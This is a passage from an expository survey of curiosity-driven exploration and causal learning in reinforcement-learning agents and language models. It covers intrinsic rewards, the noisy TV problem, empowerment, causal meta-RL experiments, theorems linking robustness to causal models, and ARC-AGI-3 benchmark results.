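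intrinsic reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The numbers themselves have no meaning. The predictor was trained on familiar kinds of images, so a large error indicates a new kind.

The table shows average final scores on six Atari games known for being hard to explore. "Prediction error" is a bonus like Pathak's, but with a fixed random encoder.

| Game | RND | Prediction error | No bonus | Average human |
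|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

According to Burda and colleagues, RND was the first method to beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. But the agent rarely finished the first level, which has four keys and six doors. To finish it, a player must save two keys for the last two doors and give up the reward for opening two earlier ones. The bonus for saving the keys was too small to make up for that loss. After collecting the rewards it knew how to get, the agent often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because it had seen few such dangerous moments.

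*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) later cast doubt on how general these results were. It tested several bonuses with the same learning algorithm, so that only the bonus differed. The newer bonuses brought no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge or the other hard games. On easier games, bonuses could lower scores, sometimes below those of agents that explored with occasional random moves. Some of the earlier progress may therefore have come from other differences in training.

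### The noisy TV

Prediction error has a well-known weakness, the noisy TV problem. Suppose a room contains a lever that always turns on a lamp, and a screen that shows the result of a fair coin flip, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the forward model predicts g for the screen, its average squared error is

½g² + ½(1 − g)² = 0.25 + (g − 0.5)²

The best prediction is 0.5, and its error is 0.25 however long the agent watches. For the lever, suppose the model also starts at 0.5 but moves halfway to the correct answer, 1, after each pull, so its predictions are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on.

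| Visit | Lever: error | Lever: fall in error after learning | Screen: error | Screen: fall in error after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Across 100 visits, the lever gives a total prediction-error reward of about 0.33 and the screen gives 25. An agent that maximizes this reward will stay at the screen.

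Pathak's encoder can ignore a television whose picture changes by itself, because the picture contains no information about the agent's action. But if the agent has a remote control and each press brings up a random picture, the change shows that the agent pressed the button, so training can lead the encoder to represent it. When Burda and colleagues added such a television to their nine-room maze, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

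The same thing can happen in a game with no television. The prediction-error agent that scored 400 in Montezuma's Revenge ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game randomly repeated the agent's previous action, so an agent near a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next.

RND avoids the simplest version of the trap, in which the screen shows only two pictures, because the predictor soon learns both and the bonus disappears. But static shows a new picture every time, so the bonus can remain high. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), agents in a three-dimensional maze could watch a noisy television at any time, and RND gave its highest rewards for doing so. Agents trained with RND did no better than agents with no bonus.

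### Learning progress and information gain

One remedy is to reward learning progress, which is the fall in prediction error, instead of the error itself. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991 and later by Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer. In the table above, the lever gives the agent a reward of 0.19 on the first visit and less on each later visit, while the screen gives none. The agent therefore pulls the lever until it has learned what the lever does, then moves on.

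The difficulty is measuring progress without too much computation, which Pathak and colleagues considered infeasible in 2017. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* had tested a bonus based on a related measure across 60 Atari games. This bonus did better than no bonus, but it led to too little exploration and did worse than a bonus based on counts.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) measures progress with two networks. One predicts the next observation. The other estimates how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is this estimate minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. Without an expected error, one unlucky prediction could look like a lack of progress.

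The experiment measured how much of a simulated environment agents explored, with and without noise. The agent drove a car in a valley, and in the noisy version an extra control froze the car and replaced what the agent saw with random numbers. Each figure below is the share of 100 regions that agents reached, averaged over five runs.

| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
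| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error with Pathak's encoder | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Learning progress lost the least to noise but was not the best choice without it. Its lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version was small compared with the standard deviation between runs, 14.6 points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the method reached meaningful scores within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million.

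Information gain measures learning in terms of beliefs. The agent has a probability distribution over the possible settings θ of its model of the world, and the reward is the amount by which an observation changes that distribution. *VIME* (2016) applied this to neural networks, and *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) gives its total reward as

r + η D_KL(p(θ | history, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | history))

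Here r is the task reward, η is the weight and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new belief is from the old one. If the agent considers it equally likely that the lever works or does nothing, it gains 1 bit from the first pull, which shows which is true. It gains nothing from later pulls, or from flipping a coin it knows to be fair. If it considers every possible bias of the coin equally likely, it gains about 0.28 bits on average from the first flip, and the average gain shrinks as its estimate improves.

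Hou and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, their learning-progress reward is zero when information gain is zero and otherwise at least a fixed multiple of it. This supports replacing information gain with learning progress, which takes less computation. Exact beliefs are usually impossible to compute for a large network, so VIME approximates them. According to *VASE* (2019), training is still slow because each reward requires a forward and a backward pass through the network.

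### Empowerment

Empowerment rewards control instead of surprise or learning. *Empowerment and Causal Learning* describes it as maximizing the mutual information between an agent's actions and their outcomes:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H(S′) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. If the lever can turn the lamp on or off, the agent has 1 bit of control over the lamp. If the lever does the opposite of the agent's choice one time in ten, control drops to about 0.53 bits. The agent has no control over the coin-flip screen, because no action changes the odds of what the screen shows.

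Empowerment therefore avoids the noisy TV problem, but the reward does not decline once the agent has mastered something. The lever still gives a reward of 1 bit on the thousandth pull, so an agent may stay where it already has control. The agent also gets no reward for learning about things it cannot affect, such as when a tide will block its path, even if its task depends on knowing this.

### From exploration to causes

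Seeking novelty does not by itself produce a causal model. If a hidden timer controls both a lamp and a door, a network can predict the door perfectly from the lamp. Its error then falls to zero and the curiosity reward ends, even if the agent has not found out whether the lamp controls the door. RND's reward is even less connected to causes, because its predictor receives a single image and never the action that led to it. Seeking novelty may lead an agent to useful evidence, but the agent also needs to make the right comparisons and build a model from them.

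Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, rewarded agents for actions that exposed errors in a causal model of their environment. In their grid world, food restored health, keys opened chests, and the layout meant that agents usually had a key when they ate. A simple causal model learned from this experience wrongly included an effect of keys on health. To correct the error, the agent had to use up its key on a chest and then eat without one.

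The researchers alternated between fitting a causal model to the agent's experience and training the agent to find errors in that model. They tried three rewards:

- Testing a link: If the model predicts that raising variable i raises variable j, the agent earns fᵢ − fⱼ, so it does best by making i high and j low.
- Setting a variable: The agent earns more the closer it brings one variable to a chosen value, with an additional term to keep the rest of its behavior similar.
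- Finding errors: The agent earns the model's total squared prediction error.

When the program placed objects at random, ordinary play was enough to find the correct model because food and keys were no longer correlated. In the two harder versions, random play and training on the game's reward almost never found it, while the new rewards often did. The reward for finding errors worked best, since the other two required the agent to first pick the right link or variable to test. This reward is similar to Pathak's, so prediction error can help an agent learn causes when applied to an explicit causal model. But people had chosen the model's variables in advance, and the researchers judged success by whether the model was correct, not by how well the agent then acted.

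*Causal Curiosity* (Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2020) used a different principle, rewarding a simulated robot hand in a way meant to encourage actions that test one property at a time. Whether a block moves when pushed depends on both its weight and friction, so the result does not show which one mattered, while lifting the block tests only its weight. The hand tried the same sequence of actions on many blocks that differed in weight, size and shape. Its reward was higher the more simply the results could be described as two groups, such as blocks that rose and blocks that stayed put. It then looked for a second difference within each group, as an experimenter would hold one factor constant while studying another.

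With no task reward, the hand learned to lift blocks to sort them by weight and to push them to separate cubes from spheres. A comparable system trained on a task reward needed about 2.5 times as much data to learn such skills. A new policy given the resulting labels, such as heavy or light, handled blocks of unfamiliar weights and sizes better than a policy trained on the same blocks without the labels. However, the agent did worse when it received the causal curiosity reward and the task reward at the same time, because the two competed. The method also requires repeating the same actions in many resettable worlds, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible outside one.

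The psychologist Alison Gopnik claims more broadly that causal learning and gaining empowerment go together. An accurate causal model shows an agent how to bring about more outcomes, and gaining control makes its model more accurate, even if that model is only implicit. One reason to take this seriously is that an agent sets its own actions, so unless it bases them on some hidden cause, a link between its actions and the outcomes reflects an effect of those actions rather than a coincidence.

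Empowerment measures how much control an agent has, but the same amount of control can fit different causal models. For example, a lever may turn on a lamp, which then opens a door, or it may open the door, which then turns on the lamp. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases. An agent can also learn about causes without gaining control, for example by finding out that a lever is broken.

Experiments with people give the idea some support. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, report that both children and adults are sensitive to controllability and variability when they intervene to learn about causes. In a 2024 study by Ruggeri and colleagues, listed in Gopnik's *Empirical Papers*, preschoolers searched longer when there was more information to gain. These findings concern how people explore. Formal tests of causal reasoning are needed to determine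 whether an empowerment reward would give an artificial agent a causal model.

### Exploring with other agents

Curiosity rewards are harder to use when a discovery requires several agents. Suppose two agents each move around a room of 100 squares, and a door opens only if both stand on particular squares at the same time. If they move at random, this happens on about one step in 10,000. A bonus for squares that are new to each agent will lead each one to its square, but the bonus may fade before they arrive together. A bonus for new combinations of squares would last longer, but the agents would have 10,000 combinations to explore, and a third agent would raise this to a million.

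Other learning agents can also act as noisy TVs. Pathak and colleagues mention them as a possible distraction because their movements may be hard to predict and irrelevant to the agent's goal. In a cooperative task, however, a partner's movements are highly relevant. Burda and colleagues note that Pathak's encoder can miss parts of the world that the agent cannot immediately affect, so it may leave out the partner's movements.

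Burda and colleagues gave a curiosity reward to both players in the table-tennis game Pong. The players shared the first layers of a network but had separate outputs for their actions, and neither was rewarded for winning points. Their rallies grew longer until they exceeded what the game program could handle. This shows that two curious players can sustain an activity together, but it is weak evidence that curiosity produces cooperation, because without a reward for winning, the players had no conflict of interest. In a social dilemma such as Gathering, tagging a rival might earn an agent as much curiosity reward as leaving it alone. Rewards for influencing other agents address interaction between agents more directly.

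### Curiosity in language models

Language models face a similar exploration problem when trained by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. A model can settle early on a few ways of answering and stop trying others. *CDE* (Dai, Song et al., 2025) added two bonuses to prevent this. The first is based on perplexity, which measures how unlikely the model found its own answer. The perplexity is 2 if the model gave every word fragment in the answer a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gave each one 0.1. The bonus favors unusual answers among the correct ones, and the paper's analysis shows that it also penalizes overconfident wrong answers.

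The second bonus is based on the variance among several estimates of the expected reward. Estimates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have a variance of 0.06, while three estimates of 0.5 have a variance of zero. Higher variance suggests that the model has had little practice with similar answers. Dai and colleagues link this bonus mathematically to counting visits.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds curiosity rewards to training on tasks whose answers no program can check. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the training program summarizes the network's internal activity for each answer as a vector. An answer earns a bonus if its vector points in a direction that few of the others share. A second bonus, for usefulness, draws on Schmidhuber's theory of learning as compression. The program standardizes both bonuses and multiplies them by 0.1, so an answer whose novelty is one standard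 deviation above average gains 0.1.

These bonuses could have a version of the noisy TV problem, because a string of random words has high perplexity and may produce unusual internal activity. The main reward therefore has to outweigh the bonus. The bonuses also encourage variety in a model's answers to a prompt, which is much narrower exploration than acting in a world to see what changes. Neither design rewards a model for testing a cause or for exploring with another agent.

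## Learning cause and effect by acting

Suppose an agent is watching a lamp and a food tray. The weather, which the agent cannot see, is good half the time. Good weather turns on the lamp and brings food, and bad weather does neither. The agent finds food every time the lamp is on, so P(food | lamp on) = 1. Then it gets a switch that controls the lamp. The switch has no effect on the weather, so when the agent turns on the lamp itself, food still comes half the time, and P(food | do(lamp on)) = 0.5. An agent that had only watched would wrongly expect the switch to bring food.

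The weather is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. Confounders are the main reason to separate three kinds of question, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged in a hierarchy often called a ladder.

| Level | Question | Probability of food |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The lamp is on. Is there food? | 1 |
| Intervention | The agent turns on the lamp. Will there be food? | 0.5 |
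| Counterfactual | The lamp was on and food came. Would food have come if the agent had turned the lamp off? | 1 |

To answer the counterfactual, the agent works out from what happened that the weather was good, imagines the lamp off in the same weather, and predicts food. Knowing the general effect of the switch is not enough, because across all days, the chance of food with the lamp turned off is 0.5.

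Watching can sometimes answer a question about intervention. Suppose the agent can see the weather, and the lamp is faulty and also comes on in half of all bad weather. The weather is then good two thirds of the times the lamp is on, so P(food | lamp on) is 2/3. The agent can still work out what the switch would do by weighting each kind of weather by how common it is overall:

P(food | do(lamp on)) = P(food | lamp on, good) × P(good) + P(food | lamp on, bad) × P(bad) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

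If the weather is hidden, the agent cannot do this sum and has to try the switch.

### Training an agent to experiment

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) investigated whether ordinary RL could teach an agent to reason this way without built-in rules about causes. They trained a network with memory on a different causal system in each episode. During testing, the network's weights were fixed, so the agent could learn about a new system only from what it remembered of the current episode, a form of in-context learning. This kind of training is called meta-reinforcement learning because it produces a procedure for learning.

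Each system had five variables in a fixed order, and a variable could affect only later ones. For each of the ten pairs, the program drew a weight of −1, 0 or 1 at random, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible graphs. A variable's value was the weighted sum of its direct causes plus a little noise, so a variable with no causes stayed near zero. The agent always saw every variable except one, which had no causes and could act as a confounder.

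An episode had five steps. In each of the first four, the agent picked a variable, the program set it to 5, and the agent saw the values of the others. In the last step, the program set a random visible variable to −5 and showed the agent which one. The agent then picked a variable and received its value as the reward. Random picks average −1.25, because one of the four variables is at −5 and the rest average 0. An agent that only avoids the variable at −5 averages 0. To do better, it has to know which variables go up when another one goes down.

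The researchers held out 408 graphs for the test, consisting of 12 random graphs and every graph that differed from one of them only in how the variables were labeled. They compared the agents with a baseline that had the exact correlations between the variables but no information about causes. Suppose raising A lowers B. Seeing B at −5 then suggests that A is high, but setting B to −5 leaves A unchanged. The baseline treated both cases alike, so it could pick A, or something A raises, over a variable that setting B to −5 would actually raise.

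The researchers trained several kinds of agent, which differed in the evidence they received.

| Evidence in the first four steps | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent picks a variable and sees a case where it happened to equal 5 | Beat the correlation baseline, but only when the variable set in the last step had causes of its own |
| The agent sets the variable to 5 | Slightly better overall (p = 0.06), and clearly better when a hidden confounder was involved |
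| The agent sets the variable to 5, and the last step reuses the noise from the step before | Better still, but only when several variables tied for best on average and the noise decided between them |

The last step in the bottom row is a counterfactual question, since it concerns what would have happened in the previous step under a different intervention. Each kind of evidence helped only in the cases where it should in theory. This pattern is more persuasive than the overall differences, because a simple shortcut would be unlikely to produce it. Agents that chose which variables to set also did better than agents whose choices were random, so they had learned something about designing experiments.

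The agents ranked in the same order when the researchers used six variables, which allow about 14 million graphs. In a test with nonlinear effects, agents that could intervene also beat those that could only watch. These systems are very small. The agent received its variables as a ready-made list, each action set one of them, and the program reserved four steps for experiments. The held-out graphs also came from the same generator as the training graphs, so the test measured transfer to new graphs within a familiar kind of system.

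### Strong agents that missed the hidden structure

The same approach failed in a more complicated game. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021), by a group that included several of the same researchers, presents a 3D video game in which a player dips stones into potions to make them more valuable and then drops them into a cauldron. A stone is worth −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The potions' effects, which the researchers call the chemistry, change from episode to episode, and there are 167,424 possible chemistries. Some regularities always hold. For example, the red and green potions have opposite effects, so a player who sees what red does knows what green will do. An episode consists of ten trials, each with three stones and twelve potions. The chemistry stays the same throughout the episode, so a player can experiment early and benefit later.

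The researchers compared two strong RL agents, VMPO and IMPALA, with two other programs. The first, an ideal observer, tracks every chemistry consistent with the evidence and searches for the best moves. The second is a simple program that applies random potions to a stone until the stone is worth 15.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| VMPO | 156.2 |
| VMPO, symbolic version | 155.4 |
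| Random potions | 145.7 |
| IMPALA | 140.2 |

The symbolic version lists the stones and potions and lets the agent choose a combination directly. VMPO did no better there after a billion training episodes, so its difficulty did not come from having to see or move. The agent's moves usually revealed the chemistry, but it used as many potions in the tenth trial as in the first, whereas the ideal observer used fewer in the tenth.

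When Wang and colleagues then gave VMPO the current chemistry as an extra input in the symbolic version, its score rose almost to the ideal observer's. Giving it a list of the chemistries still consistent with the evidence also helped a great deal. The agent could therefore use knowledge of the chemistry but had not learned to infer it.

An extra training task also helped, even though the agent received no additional information when tested. The researchers trained the network to report how many stones and potions of each type were present, and its score in the symbolic version then came close to the ideal observer's. The task did not involve inferring causes, so its effect suggests that the agent had been representing the objects too poorly to learn how they interacted. In the 3D version, the best results required both the extra task and information about the chemistry.

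The different rewards may also help explain why Dasgupta and colleagues' agents succeeded and those in *Alchemy* did not. In Dasgupta and colleagues' task, random choices lost points and ignoring causes earned nothing on average. In *Alchemy*, using potions at random earned about half the ideal score, so an agent could do fairly well with a shortcut that ignored the chemistry. Neither group tested this explanation, but it suggests that agents may learn little about hidden causes if guessing also scores well.

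### Learning from other people's experiments

The agents in both studies acted during their own training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) questioned whether this is necessary. They compared learning without acting to learning to be a scientist by reading a textbook about past experiments.

In one experiment, a network was trained only to imitate recordings of an expert. In systems of five variables, A to E, the expert set each variable in turn, observed the results, and then chose the setting that would most raise a named target. D never affected E in the recordings, even indirectly, but in the test the strongest influence on E ran through D, and the network had to discover this by experimenting. It scored close to the best possible. Its choices also matched the expert's more often than they matched simpler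 rules, such as repeating whichever setting had been followed by the highest value of E.

In a second version, only five of the ten variables mattered in each episode, and a cue marked them. The agent learned to experiment on just the marked variables, even in combinations that the expert had never tested in the recordings.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In a text game, it had to find out whether color, shape or texture determined the reward. It could change one feature of an object to make it unique, then pick up the object and see whether it earned the reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features, and the test used the third. The model succeeded with the third feature only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. Explanations also helped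 the game-playing agents. In one experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in color, shape and texture, so the agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture.

Pearl argued that a system that optimizes some property of observed data, without reference to the world outside the data, can learn only associations. Lampinen and colleagues replied that learning passively is different from learning only from observations. Someone who reads a scientific paper, for example, learns from experiments without running them. Text on the internet includes many reports of people changing something and describing what happened, so a language model can also learn from interventions it didn't make.

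This weakens the case that a learner must act during training, but somebody must have intervened in the recordings it learns from. If the recordings showed only the lamp and the food, with nobody touching the switch, imitation would not reveal that the switch was useless. The agents also had to intervene in the test, because watching alone was not enough to find the new structure. The expert's demonstrations were close to optimal, whereas real records of experiments are often incomplete or confused. Lampinen and colleagues themselves expect active training to produce more robust strategies. Simulators are useful partly because they let an agent try experiments nobody has recorded, as the robot hand trained with causal curiosity did.

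### Why robust agents need causal models

Richens and Everitt instead started with an agent that already copes with change and proved that a causal model can be inferred from its choices.

Suppose an agent bets on whether food will come. A correct bet on food pays 3, a correct bet on no food pays 1, and a wrong bet pays nothing, so betting on food is better whenever the chance of food is above 1/4. Now an experimenter turns on the lamp with probability p and otherwise empties the tray. The agent knows p but cannot see the weather or the lamp.

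Let q be P(food | do(lamp on)). The chance of food is then pq, and the best bet changes from "no food" to "food" at p = 1/(4q). If the lamp really brought food, q would be 1 and the best bet would change at p = 0.25. In the weather example, q is 0.5, so it changes at p = 0.5. The experimenter can raise p until the agent changes its bet, then calculate q from that value of p without looking inside the agent. The proof uses many such mixtures to recover every causal link and probability that affects the payoff.

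An imperfect agent gives a less precise measurement. In this example, the wrong bet lowers the average payoff by |4pq − 1|. An agent whose regret is at most 0.1 could change its bet anywhere between p = 0.45 and p = 0.55, so the experimenter's estimate of q would lie between about 0.45 and 0.56. In general, the error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. The experimenter may not be able to recover weak causal links from such an agent.

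The theorem depends on several conditions besides the requirement that the agent's decision does not affect its environment:

- The agent has to do well under all mixtures of local interventions on the environment's variables, including variables it cannot see. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that ignores the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant.
- The best decision has to depend on the environment. An agent that should always make the same bet has no need of a model.
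- The environment must not be one of the rare cases where the numbers happen to hide a causal link, for instance because a variable changes how widely the payoff varies but not its average.

The theorem shows that an agent needs a causal model even when it is told what has changed. Coping with unannounced changes is harder, so it also requires a causal model.

Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after any such change, and for any payoff that depends on the same variables. Small errors in the model lead to small regret. A good causal model and good decisions under all these changes therefore contain the same information. This means more training cannot make an agent robust if its data leave the causal structure undetermined. An agent that has only watched the lamp cannot know how to bet when someone else controls it, however large its network.

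### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. They varied the agent's goals and kept the environment the same. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From the agent's choices alone, it is possible to estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given result. The error is at most

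√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an action that works half the time, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent is optimal and can handle 51 subgoals. If the agent succeeds only half as often as an optimal one, the limit rises to about 0.14. Long goals therefore reveal a lot about what an agent has learned, even if it often fails at them.

The method gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways, such as getting a lever to work more than six times in ten pulls or getting it to work six times or fewer. If the agent's first move shows which option it has chosen, that indicates which one it predicts is more likely to succeed. Repeating this with other thresholds narrows down how reliable the lever is. Richens and colleagues tried a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's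 assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

They also proved that an agent needs no such model if all its goals concern only the next step. The model in their theorem can also leave out causes that the earlier theorem requires. If a lamp and a door always change in the same step, an agent may know exactly what follows each of its actions without knowing whether the lamp moves the door or the door switches on the lamp. That knowledge is enough to pursue new goals in the same environment, but not to cope when someone disconnects the lamp from the door.

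The 2025 proof assumed that the agent sees everything relevant in its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the conclusion to agents that see only part of it.

### From theorems to trained agents

These theorems describe what must be true of an agent that performs well across a very wide range of changes or goals, but they do not show that any training method will produce one. Richens and Everitt say that rewarding an agent in many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but that it cannot learn one if its data do not determine the causes. The Alchemy agents failed even though their evidence did determine the causes.

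An agent can contain a model without reasoning causally. A table that listed the right bet for every value of p would satisfy the first theorem, since an experimenter could calculate q from it, but looking up a bet in it would not be causal reasoning. Richens and colleagues similarly say that their proof does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. Researchers have to look inside the network to find that out. Richens and Everitt cite a study of a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. When the researchers changed the model's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to fit the altered board.

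The 2025 theorem also complicates the proposal to train agents among other learners, because it requires only a single agent with simple navigation goals. Richens and colleagues suggest that the demands of social life may therefore not be needed to explain abilities such as causal reasoning. Other learners may still be a good source of varied tasks.

### Language models and blickets

The blicket detector, which Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000, is a standard psychological test of whether people can find a causal rule by experimenting. It is a box that lights up when someone places the right objects, called blickets, on it. Under a disjunctive rule, any one blicket is enough, while a conjunctive rule requires two or more together.

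Suppose there are three objects and the box needs both A and B to light. Testing one object at a time never lights it, so someone who considers only disjunctive rules will conclude that none of the objects is a blicket. Testing A and B together lights the box, but that result alone would also fit a disjunctive rule, so it takes both kinds of test to identify the rule.

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which agents built on language models reliably found disjunctive rules but failed on conjunctive ones. Adults tend to make the same mistake, while young children explore with less bias. Models may pick up the bias from text written by adults, though a preference for simpler rules would also produce it. The paper also reports that 17 language models, including GPT-4, scored near chance in a 2024 test of inferring causes from correlations described in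 words. Fine-tuned models did not generalize when the questions changed. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result is weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

Newer models are harder to test because their training data probably includes descriptions of blickets. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) therefore called the objects "nexioms" when it compared people with six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek's reasoning model. Each model ran its own experiments in 24 trials with disjunctive rules and 24 with conjunctive ones, and had to identify both the objects and the rule. Asking for both is useful because a model can identify the right objects but get the rule wrong.

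Developers can also use such problems for training. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of RL tasks with answers a program can check, includes one based on blickets. The model reads a list of results and predicts whether a new combination will turn on the light, answering "on", "off" or "undetermined". In the sample problem, a yellow metal sphere and a red metal cylinder turn on the light together, and neither appears alone. If the question were about the sphere by itself, the right answer would be "undetermined", and a model that answered "on" would lose the reward.

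The sample question is much easier, though. It asks about a yellow rubber cylinder, and the first result listed is that a yellow rubber cylinder turns on the light, so the model only has to find that line. Even the harder questions train a model to interpret experiments that someone else chose. To train it to choose experiments itself, the program would have to let it decide which objects to put on the detector, as Dasgupta and colleagues let their agents decide which variables to set.

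### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, requires models to explore on their own. It consists of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions or stated goal. A player has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and then plan. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games.

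The scoring penalizes trial and error. On each level, the model's score is (human actions ÷ model actions)², up to a maximum of 1. The human count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needed 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores 25%. If the model needs 100, it scores 1%. A total of 60% therefore does not mean the model solved 60% of the games.

| Date | Model | Setup | Score |
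|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's standard setup | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's standard setup | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's standard setup | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's standard setup | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Setup that preserves its reasoning | 99.9% |

The first figure comes from ARC Prize's April revision of its paper. At launch, the best reported score was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The last two figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on September 3. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other setup preserves its reasoning between actions and condenses long histories, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% reflects how much the model could remember.

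Memory had made a large difference to an earlier model too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of two similar settings on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% with them. An experiment is of little use to an agent that forgets its reasoning about the result, so a low score in the standard setup may understate how well a model can reason about causes.

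Some of what ARC Prize observed looks like causal learning. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which would be very hard to do by trying things at random. It also wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning its moves. To check whether these rules guide its play, researchers could change one in its notes and see whether its moves change to match.

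But the score combines exploring, modeling, finding goals and planning, so it doesn't separately measure how well a model does each. It also doesn't isolate the problem in the lamp example. When a player moves a block and a door opens, the player has already intervened, so it can learn what its moves do without having to tell a cause from a correlation. A more direct test would include a misleading sign, such as a light that comes on before each success but has no effect on it, and then let the player control the light.

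High scores may also reflect familiarity with this type of game. At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one known game with the help of software written for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Claude Opus 5 had no such software in the official test, but Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's official result with its score on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

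Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar puzzles, but he cannot tell from his test what data Anthropic used. Anthropic has not explained the improvement. If practice in many interactive games produced the improvement, that would be some evidence for training in varied worlds. But a model that knows the rules before its first move has not discovered them by experimenting, and its poor result on the unusual combination suggests that some of what it learned was specific to the genre.

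## Embodied training in simulated worlds

ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration without giving the player a body. An embodied agent acts from a particular place in a physical or simulated space. It has to move to see what is out of view, and it changes its surroundings by pushing, carrying or using things. Researchers mostly train such agents in simulators, because collecting enough experience on a real robot is slow and expensive.

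### Arguments for and against a body

Proponents think a body should help for three reasons. Actions in a physical world have consistent consequences, so a cup pushed off a table falls whatever its color. An embodied agent also chooses its own data, so it can try lifting a box to find out how heavy it is. Finally, objects persist, which gives the agent a reason to keep track of a ball that has rolled behind a wall.

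Some of these ideas come from the study of children, such as Alison Gopnik's claim that causal learning and gaining control go together. In *CausalWorld*, Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues (2020) designed robot tasks around building with blocks because children develop spatial skills that way. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) argue that models trained on static internet data are passive and therefore poor at physical tasks. They cite David Silver and Richard Sutton, who expect an "era of experience" in which agents learn mainly by interacting with their environments, and Fei-Fei Li, who calls for "spatial intelligence". They also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers mastered chess more easily than clearing a dinner table.

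However, models trained on text seem to acquire much of this without a body. Lampinen and colleagues argued that text contains many reports of other people's interventions, and the language model trained on Othello moves tracked the state of a board it was never shown. An agent can also choose its own data without a body, as Dasgupta and colleagues' agents did when they learned to experiment on lists of numbers.

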